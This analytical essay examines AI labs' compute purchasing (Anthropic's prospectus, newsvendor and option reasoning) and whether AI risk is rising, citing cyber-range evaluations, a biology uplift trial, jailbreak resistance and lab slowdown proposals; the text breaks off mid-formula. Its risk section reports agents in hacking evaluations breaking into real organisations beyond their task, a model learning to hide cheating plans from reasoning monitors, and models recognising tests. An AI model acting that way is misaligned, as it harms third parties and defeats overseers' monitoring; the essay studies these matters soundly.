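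Interest rates rose in the late summer of 2026, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish would expect if investors were coming to believe in transformative AI. But the companies building data centres were also borrowing heavily, which can raise rates whether or not the data centres ever become profitable. If the theory is right, smaller builders will have to pay more to renew their loans as the world becomes more convinced that AI will transform the economy.

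## Deciding how much to commit and when

A company that builds AI models has to book computing capacity a year or more before its customers need it, and often can't cancel, whereas an investor who loses faith in AI can usually sell the same day. The company therefore has to turn an uncertain forecast into a single dollar amount. Guessing too high or too low costs money, but rarely the same amount.

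### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, is the most detailed public record of such a decision. According to The Indian Express (2026), the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 55% of revenue, down from 201%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that only $2.4 billion of this spending went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

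Anthropic had bought much of this capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, so its bill was largely fixed when demand grew rapidly. Revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If demand fell short of expectations, a fixed bill would push revenue per dollar down in the same way.

The future payments are far larger. The New York Times counted Anthropic agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, a figure that mixes firm minimums with ceilings and estimates. Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then reported $895.4 billion on 2 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that about $213.8 billion of this is for deals that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that still have unmet conditions. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion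 of likely payments because those deals have no fixed price.

Exit terms differ a great deal between suppliers. The table combines Tom's Hardware's list with changes from a later amendment, which TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* reports.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | No, except on default |
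| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Yes for $34.9 billion, because Lambda missed a deadline |

Anthropic's customers have much more freedom to cut their spending than Anthropic does. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). In June, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic's suppliers expect $70.7 billion from it in the 12 months from October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

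Anthropic told investors, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time", and it had already declined. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives quarterly growth of 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. An operating profit of $974 million also became a loss of $567 million, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. So in the same quarter, Anthropic had too little compute for its current customers and was promising to buy a vast amount for future ones.

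Investors were willing to fund this. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97 on the first day. The company itself receives about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports another $26 billion from a private sale to six technology companies, several of them its suppliers. Added to the $131.8 billion it held at the end of September, this gives Anthropic about $237 billion.

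If growth stopped, that money would run out in the second half of 2030. At the third quarter's rate, revenue would be $67.8 billion a year. Excluding share-based pay, costs other than compute were about 35% of revenue in the first half, so about $44 billion a year would be left for compute. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, with $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year after that. The shortfall would therefore be $27 billion in the first year and $73 billion a year after that.

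Anthropic could survive almost four years without growth, and longer if it cancelled what it can. To prosper, it needs much more revenue. Keeping compute at 55% of revenue would require average revenue of about $213 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) likewise concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions.

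### Wrong by a year

In February 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, given that Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within a few years. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less certain when it would bring in revenue (Fortune, 2026). He gave the example of a lab that buys enough compute for the geniuses to arrive in mid-2027, and said that if they arrive in mid-2028 instead, "you go bankrupt" (Founderboat, 2026).

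The faster a company expects its revenue to grow, the more dangerous a delay is. If revenue multiplies by *g* each year but arrives a year late, the company has 1/*g* of the revenue it planned for when the bills come due. That is 10% if revenue grows tenfold a year, a third if it triples, and two-thirds if it grows by 50%.

Anthropic did not place the order Amodei was describing. On the figures above, a year of zero growth would cost it about $27 billion, which it can afford. Zvi's review of the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), says that Anthropic's spending seems more cautious than its forecasts, but accepts that overextending during tenfold growth is fatal. But Anthropic still raised its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the end of June.

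### The newsvendor problem

A company ordering compute faces a version of what economists call the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to order the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, but if the seller orders too few, they lose the profit on each extra paper they could have sold.

A hypothetical AI company will face demand next year of $15 billion, $30 billion or $60 billion, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each dollar of compute supports $1.50 of revenue, so meeting those levels of demand takes $10 billion, $20 billion or $40 billion of compute. The company has to decide now how much compute to buy, and it has no other costs. Profits are in billions of dollars.

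| Compute bought | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| $20 billion | −5 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |
| $40 billion | −25 | −10 | 20 | −5.5 |

The boom and the slump are equally likely, and average demand is $34.5 billion, but the company should buy only enough to meet $30 billion of demand. If it prepares for the boom, it loses money on average.

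In general, a company should keep adding capacity while the chance of using the next unit is greater than its cost divided by the revenue it would bring in. Here that ratio is 1/1.5, or 67%. Demand has a 70% chance of exceeding $15 billion but only a 30% chance of exceeding $30 billion, so the company should build past the first level and stop before the second.

Suppose instead that each dollar of compute supports $4 of revenue. The required chance falls to 25%, and the company should now build enough to support $60 billion of revenue. Its expected profit is $19.5 billion, compared with $18 billion if it builds for the middle case and $11.25 billion for the low one. It has a 70% chance of ending up with idle capacity, but that outcome would not mean the decision was wrong. Two companies with the same forecast can therefore be right to order very different amounts of compute if they earn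 different revenue per dollar of it.

Anthropic's own ratio is hard to determine because most of its compute went to research, which brings in no immediate sales. Counting all compute, revenue was $2.08 per dollar spent, so the required chance is 48%, which means ordering for roughly the middle of the forecast. Counting only the compute that served customers, revenue was about $6.80 per dollar, and the required chance is 15%. Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool, so it can also take capacity from research when customers want more, but this delays its next model.

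If a company can rent compute short-term, it loses only the extra cost of renting when it orders too little. If rented compute costs 1.5 times as much as booked compute, the company should book only what it has at least a 67% chance of needing. In the $4 example, it should go back to booking for $30 billion and rent the rest if demand is high, which raises its expected profit to $23.6 billion. This works only if spare chips are available to rent when every AI company wants them.

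### When a bad year is the last one

In the first example, the middle order earns $0.5 billion more than the small one on average, but it has a 0.3 probability of losing $5 billion. A company with $50 billion in the bank can absorb that loss, but one with $4 billion would be unable to pay its bills and would lose its future profits as well as this year's money.

Suppose those future profits are worth *V* billion dollars. The middle order is then worth 5.5 − 0.3*V* billion dollars, while the small order, which never puts the company at risk, is worth $5 billion. The small order is better whenever *V* is more than about 1.7, as it would be for almost any company worth running. A company that took the middle order's risk every year would have only a 17% chance of surviving five years, however attractive the average outcome looked.

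A company can try to raise more money, but this gets harder just when it needs the money. Some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after it showed them its finances, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Under one contract, Anthropic can cover some of its Broadcom lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. But if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes at a discount to the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

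A lab should therefore treat a loan it might get later as a poor substitute for cash it already has. The share sale left existing owners with a smaller part of the company, but it raised the money before any slump.

### Pichai's case for buying more

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, took the opposite view in July 2024. He told investors that for Google the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. If Google overbuilt, he said, the equipment would last a long time and the company could use it for other things.

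This argument works well for Google in particular. In the example with $1.50 of revenue per dollar, suppose idle compute can do other work, such as running a search engine, worth 80 cents on the dollar. The largest order then has an expected profit of $8.1 billion, slightly more than the middle order's $7.9 billion, and its worst result is a loss of $1 billion instead of $25 billion. If that work is worth only 60 cents on the dollar, the middle order is still best. Google also earns enough from advertising to survive a bad guess.

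A lab that sells only AI has fewer uses for idle chips, so it can't assume Pichai's conclusion applies to it. But buying too little can still hurt it. If short-term compute cost Anthropic 50% more than booked compute, it overpaid by about $1.7 billion in the third quarter, three times its operating loss. Even a 13% premium would account for the whole loss. The company also says demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so it has presumably lost sales.

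Events of the last two years have supported Pichai's view, but demand happened to be high, and a decision that pays off in a boom may still have been too risky. The argument is also weaker when all the large companies act on it, because they can end up like the two department stores in Burry's example.

Google has passed some of its risk to Anthropic, which must pay Google at least $121.3 billion whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. This protects Google in an ordinary slowdown but not in one severe enough to stop Anthropic paying. Broadcom has kept more of the risk in its own leasing deal, because it could owe the lenders up to about $43 billion if Anthropic fails to pay.

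### When it pays to wait

Fast progress also gives buyers a reason to delay. In 1999, the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues published a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, on when a researcher with a long calculation and a fixed budget should wait and buy a faster computer later.

Suppose the calculation would take *T* months on today's computer, and the speed that the budget buys doubles every *d* months. A researcher who waits *w* months and then starts will finish after

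*F*(*w*) = *w* + *T* × 2^(−*w*/*d*)

months. The first term is the time lost by waiting, and the second is the running time on the better machine. The slope of this curve at *w* = 0 is 1 − *T* ln 2/*d*. If the slope is negative, a short wait brings the finish forward, and that happens when

*T* > *d*/ln 2

If computer speed doubles every 18 months, as was usual then, waiting for a faster machine gives an earlier finish only for calculations that would take more than 26 months. A calculation that would take 52 months should start after 18 months, on a machine twice as fast. It then takes 26 months and finishes at month 44, eight months sooner than if it had started immediately.

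AI is improving much faster. At Epoch AI's lowest estimate, a ninefold fall each year, the price of a given capability halves every 3.8 months, so waiting helps with jobs longer than about 5.5 months. If a firm wants AI to rewrite its old software, and the job would take a year on a fixed monthly budget at today's prices, then by the astronomers' reasoning the firm should wait 4.3 months before starting. The work would then take 5.5 months, so the firm would finish more than two months sooner and spend less than half as much.

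But the astronomers assumed that nobody could change computers halfway through. A firm that rents AI can start today and switch to each cheaper model as it appears. If the price falls smoothly, this firm finishes after about 6.3 months, well ahead of the firm that waited, and spends only about 16% more. Rapid progress is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid being locked in than to delay starting.

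Developers can't easily change methods in the middle of a training run. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months. At that rate, a run that would take longer than about 11.5 months should start later.

Buying equipment for a continuing business needs a different test, because waiting also means going without the income it would earn. Suppose a set of chips costs $100, an equally good set will cost $70 in a year, and financing costs 10% a year. Waiting saves $30 on the price and $10 in financing. The business should buy now only if it expects to earn more than $40 from the chips in the first year, after running costs.

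That comparison assumes chips will be available next year at the lower price. If a shortage raises the price to $120, the buyer who waits pays $20 more, saves $10 in financing and loses a year's income. Long lead times also make waiting less attractive. A company that needs a data centre in early 2028 and has to book 15 months ahead must decide in late 2026. Any cheaper chips it might have bought in 2027 would arrive too late.

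A firm can be justified in starting to use AI before the direct savings are large enough, because of what it learns. A bank may need a year to sort out its records, decide who checks the AI's answers and find out which complaints the AI handles badly. If it waits to start this work until the models are good enough, it will be a year late. Most of the work remains useful when the model changes, although prompting techniques specific to one model may be useless with the next. The bank can learn a lot from a small trial, so the value of learning is a weak reason to sign a large contract.

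Competition is harder to judge, since the advantage of a better model seems to last only months. Being late matters more if customers stay with the first good supplier, or if an early lead builds on itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. If that claim is true, waiting until next year to buy chips at a 30% discount is hardly worth considering. But rivals can tell their investors the same thing, and the companies' combined rush to buy helps keep chips scarce.

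### What the right to stop is worth

A staged contract lets a company commit to a small amount now and decide on the rest when it knows more. Suppose the company in the original example buys $10 billion of compute and can buy more at the same price once it has seen demand. Its profit is $5 billion, $10 billion or $20 billion, depending on demand, and its expected profit is $11.5 billion. The best single order had an expected profit of $5.5 billion, so the company should be willing to pay up to $6 billion for this flexibility.

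Suppliers will usually charge for this flexibility by raising the price of the later compute. If that compute costs 20% more, the expected profit is still $8.9 billion, and the company never loses money. Ordering in stages beats the best single order until the premium reaches about 46%. Flexibility is worth this much because demand is so uncertain. If the company knew that demand would be $30 billion, it would do best to buy $20 billion of compute upfront and pay no premium.

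Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI is partly of this kind. At full delivery it costs about $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic can give notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. If demand is weaker than expected next spring, Anthropic can therefore end a large expense within months. However, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI has the same right to cancel.

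That makes the right less valuable than it looks. SpaceXAI is most likely to want its chips back when compute is scarce and someone else will pay more, which is also when Anthropic will need them most. If the supplier in the example withdraws the extra capacity whenever demand is high, the company's expected profit falls from $11.5 billion to $7 billion, and staging loses three-quarters of its value. A buyer who wants protection against both kinds of mistake needs a right to leave that the supplier doesn't also have.

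If a data centre takes 15 months to build, an option on it is useful only if the supplier has already started building, before anyone knows whether the capacity will sell. The supplier then bears the risk that the building will sit empty. A large cloud company can often rent the space to another customer, but a small one that has borrowed heavily may fail, and the buyer would then lose the option.

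Anthropic now offers large customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. Even a 30% discount may be a bad deal when prices are falling this fast. The offer is much better if the customer can spend the committed money on any future model at the price at the time, because the customer still benefits from falling prices and the only risk is buying more AI than it needs.

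## Working out whether better AI means more risk

Safety researchers look at the same rising charts as investors, and they too need more than the charts to reach their conclusion. Written out in full, their argument has three premises:

1. AI capability is rising quickly.
2. The harm that AI systems can do rises with their capability.
3. Safeguards are not improving as fast.

If all three are true, AI will do more harm as it improves. "Safeguards" has to cover everything that could stop a capability from causing damage, including a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, the developer's filters and monitoring, and the target's own defences.

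The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for work that a computer can check. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises alone, though people often stop there. American cars are far faster than they were in the 1920s, yet deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% because brakes, roads, seat belts and laws also improved.

A simple formula shows how fast safeguards have to improve:

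harm = *U* × *s*

where *U* is the harm that would happen without safeguards and *s* is the share that gets past them. If *U* quadruples while *s* falls from 20% to 4%, harm falls by a fifth. If *s* falls only to 10%, harm doubles. When *U* doubles every year, safeguards have to halve their failure rate every year just to keep harm level. A filter that stops 90% of attacks this year must stop 95% next year and 97.5% the year after.

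Better safeguards can offset a rise in *U*. The improvement that Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-4's resistance to one jailbreak would offset a 2.5-fold rise for that attack. But future safeguards could be weaker than today's, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Cyber attacks

The second premise is best supported in hacking, where the whole job takes place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models, often before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to self-contained problems in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results for old and new models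 are comparable. It reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. It is hard to say how much better, because the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time. AISI did not know whether the two models had started a faster trend.

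A real attack also requires many steps in a row, so AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, though ten attempts are too few to show that it was better. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

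AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two had. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

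Those conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and the network ran automated security software but had no security team. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But AISI thinks a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of what the models can do, but the results are not a minimum estimate of the risk to a company with good security staff.

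*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gives a more mixed verdict on the earlier of the two models. It concludes that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it scored 52% for evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the evasion result holds more widely, models have become much better at breaking into systems but no better at avoiding detection, and a security team would make more difference than AISI's test could show.

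None of these tests measures harm, and the evidence from real attacks is thinner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC found the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and AI tools gave them no ability ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

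Low running costs alone can let attackers do a lot of damage. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a criminal with $100,000 and an equally good model without safeguards could pay for about 600 attempts. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

In late November, a cyberattack took down online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI had enabled the attack. He did not say how, and Downing Street would say only that the attack's speed and nature suggested AI tools (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Until investigators report their findings, these statements are weak evidence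 about what AI contributed.

### A trial with 153 novices

In biology, the worry is that a chatbot could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus. Models score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but a would-be attacker also has to do the work by hand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to chatbots and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, everyone worked without instruction on harmless tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

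The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. Chatbot users did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but chance could plausibly explain that gap too. They also tended to get further through each task before failing.

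Nine successes among 153 people are too few for a precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but a fivefold one looks very unlikely for these people and models.

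The trial used models from mid-2025, all without their safety filters. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, several versions of Gemini 2.5, and a range of OpenAI models that included o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last third of the sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence about the models of December 2026 is relying on systems more than a year old, and AI models have repeatedly changed a lot within a year.

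By contrast, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that in AISI's own research, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. This need not contradict the trial, since a chatbot can write most of a plan by itself but can't do lab work such as keeping cells alive. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense for people trying to learn a manual skill.

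The second premise is therefore weaker in biology than in hacking, at least for novices. A trial of novices can't show how much AI would help trained biologists, because they can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skills.

### Agents that attacked the wrong targets

AI can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations with faulty settings. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, far outside their task.

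These incidents support the second premise in a way that benchmarks can't, because a weaker model that strayed from its task would have failed to break into anything. But they all began in tests of hacking ability, where someone had told the agents to attack a target, so they don't show how often an agent doing office work would do something similar. We also know only of the cases that operators noticed and chose to publish, so the true number could be higher.

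AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. By 1 October, it was ready to resume most of its work, and it ran Zero Energy with the internet off. The repair took only two months, but it was relatively easy because a laboratory can take its agents offline, which isn't an option for a customer who wants an agent to book travel.

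### Are safeguards keeping up?

Forecasters can quote a doubling time for AI's hacking ability, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for safeguards. The missing figure is the biggest gap in the argument that risk is rising, and it equally weakens the argument for worrying less.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. AISI's experts look for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took about 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. That is more than five doublings in six months, faster than any trend in capability. However, the comparison covers only two models, and AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

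Developers report progress too. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in long sessions. The company also monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning. Before employees can use a model, it has to pass an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it pursues what its developers intend. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study in which AI systems reduced alignment failures. If AI can do both safety and capability research, the two might speed up together. But such a system needs a score to work toward, and the most worrying failures may be the ones nobody has a score for.

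Developers have also said that monitoring is getting harder. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations warned that reading a model's written reasoning was a useful but fragile way to catch bad intentions. OpenAI researchers had already found that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Anthropic reported the same year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

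Developers of open-weight models can't control how people use them. AISI found that these models trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and has since measured a narrower gap. Haigh puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A perfect filter on Astra would therefore keep that level of ability from most criminals for only about half a year.

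On this evidence, the third premise is unproven for attacks through a developer's own service, where safeguards have clearly improved. It is much more convincing for attacks with open models, because then the last line of defence is the victim's own network. Haigh wants companies to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days and to replace internet-facing systems they can't patch or monitor, but many organisations took years to make smaller changes.

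### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei wants to slow the technology until safeguards catch up. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

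Anthropic similarly warns investors in its prospectus that its models' capabilities may improve faster than its safety methods. The prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times, also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or if the systems replicate or act with a high degree of autonomy.

Whether slowing down would help depends on what happens to safeguards in the meantime. The table uses invented rates for *U*, the harm without safeguards, and *s*, the share of that harm that gets past them.

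| Case | *U* doubles every | *s* halves every | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 months | 6 months | Doubles every 12 months |
| Only capability slows | 8 months | 6 months | Halves every 24 months |
| Capability and safeguards both slow | 8 months | 12 months | Doubles every 24 months |

Slowing down solves the problem in the second case but only postpones it in the third, because progress on safeguards slows as much as progress on models. The strongest objection to Amodei is that the third case may be closer to the truth. Safety researchers need advanced models to study, and if AI systems are now good at reducing alignment failures, weaker systems will presumably be worse at it.

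Amodei has a good reply, which is that many safeguards take about as long to put in place whichever AI model is available. Examples include replacing an old government computer system and passing legislation such as Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law. For these defences, every extra month before the next jump in capability helps, even if alignment research slows.

Getting everyone to do it is the harder problem. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit the evaluators by itself but still won't slow down alone. That is a reasonable position for a company, but it makes the proposal depend on rivals and governments that have so far agreed to very little.

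### Capability or deployment?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this approach to risk puts too much weight on the model. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that danger depends more on how people deploy AI, and what powers they give it, than on how capable it is. For example, a request for a polite business email doesn't show whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster. Training the model to refuse would mostly block honest salesmen, so the better defences are downstream, in email filters and in banks' checks on unusual payments.

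The NCSC's findings fit this well. If attackers are using familiar weaknesses, a company that fixes them is safer against every model, including unreleased ones. The accidents fit too, since an agent without internet access can't attack a stranger.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that deployment is slow only for people who follow rules. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff before it relies on a new model, whereas a criminal can start using it the same day. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so they did their damage before the public had any say in how to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that a company's tests are also a deployment, and that OpenAI gave those agents too much freedom. But Zero Energy was supposed to be a network where somebody had already taken most of the sensible precautions. Precautions have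 to improve as models do, so capability still determines how soon better ones are needed.

Michael Burry is less worried still, and said in the January debate that catastrophic risks from AI did not trouble him much. He had grown up with nuclear drills at school and had seen *Terminator* more than thirty years ago, and he concluded, "I figure humans will adapt." He was more concerned that doctors who rely on chatbots would forget their medical knowledge.

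Most predicted catastrophes don't happen, which supports Burry's view. But the Cold War is an odd example to choose, because people adapted to nuclear weapons with treaties, hotlines, locks on the warheads and school drills, all of which somebody had to worry about first. Burry was also speaking before Mythos, Zero Energy and the summer's break-ins. He might well say the same today, but he would have to account for these developments.

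### What defenders gain

AI also helps defenders. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking ability, but its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that the same advances can strengthen defences. AISI says defenders have already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities. Defenders also have some natural advantages, because they can read their own code, test it before release and sometimes use a new model months before criminals get anything similar.

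Defenders also have to be thorough. If a network has 100 exploitable flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw that remains, fixing 90 of them still leaves a 65% chance that the attacker finds at least one of the other ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Fixing 99 lowers the chance to 10%. Most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs, which are usually the most tedious and often involve old systems that people are reluctant to change.

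The optimistic view of AI in cyber defence is probably right about large software companies, which can release a fix the day after they find a flaw. A small council gets much less from a model that finds 400 problems, because its one overworked IT manager can't fix them quickly. Better tools may well make everyone safer over several years, but the danger is greatest while attackers have the new models and most of their targets haven't yet fixed the flaws those models can find.

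### Warnings as advertising

Many people suspect that AI companies talk about danger because it makes their products sound powerful. Quartz observed that an earlier Amodei essay also read as a positioning statement. Hindustan Times mentions a more specific charge, that the regulation he calls for would hold back open-weight models and benefit the closed ones that companies like Anthropic sell.

In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Ojha rejects the charge and sees a chief executive who feels a genuine duty to describe what he thinks is coming. Ojha may be right, but outsiders can't test a chief executive's sincerity, and his predictions could be sincere and still be wrong.

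Evidence from people with nothing to sell is a better answer to the advertising theory. AISI has no model on the market, and its mistake over Zero Energy was to underestimate AI, since it had expected the network to survive the year. The prospectus also fits that theory poorly. Mowshowitz complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". If fear helped to sell shares, the prospectus for an $81.3 billion sale would have been the place to use it. The warnings it does contain are weak evidence either way, because companies have to disclose serious risks to investors and their lawyers tend to list everything.

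The charge is a stronger objection to the proposed rule than to the warning about hacking. A rule that slows everyone at the frontier protects the companies already there, and the companies proposing it know that. Governments can take the evidence about hacking seriously and still ask someone other than Anthropic or OpenAI to write the rule.

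## Setting safety thresholds and lead times

A safeguard has to be working before the capability it guards against arrives. Developers try to ensure this by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have promised stronger protections. A company that starts building safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold will be late by however long the building takes, so it also needs a lower threshold at which to start.

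### Working back from the danger

Suppose a security team is worried about a model that could carry out, unaided, a break-in that would take a skilled hacker a month. As a measurable sign of that ability, the team chooses a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks. The best model's time horizon is 16 hours, the figure METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, mostly on software tasks. Newer models have presumably passed it. The team's safeguard will take 300 days to build and test.

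The horizon has to grow tenfold, which takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 doublings. If each doubling takes *d* days, the number of days until the threshold is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*₁/*H*₀)

where *H*₀ is today's horizon and *H*₁ is the threshold. To find the horizon at which work must begin, the team runs the trend backwards from the threshold by the lead time *L*:

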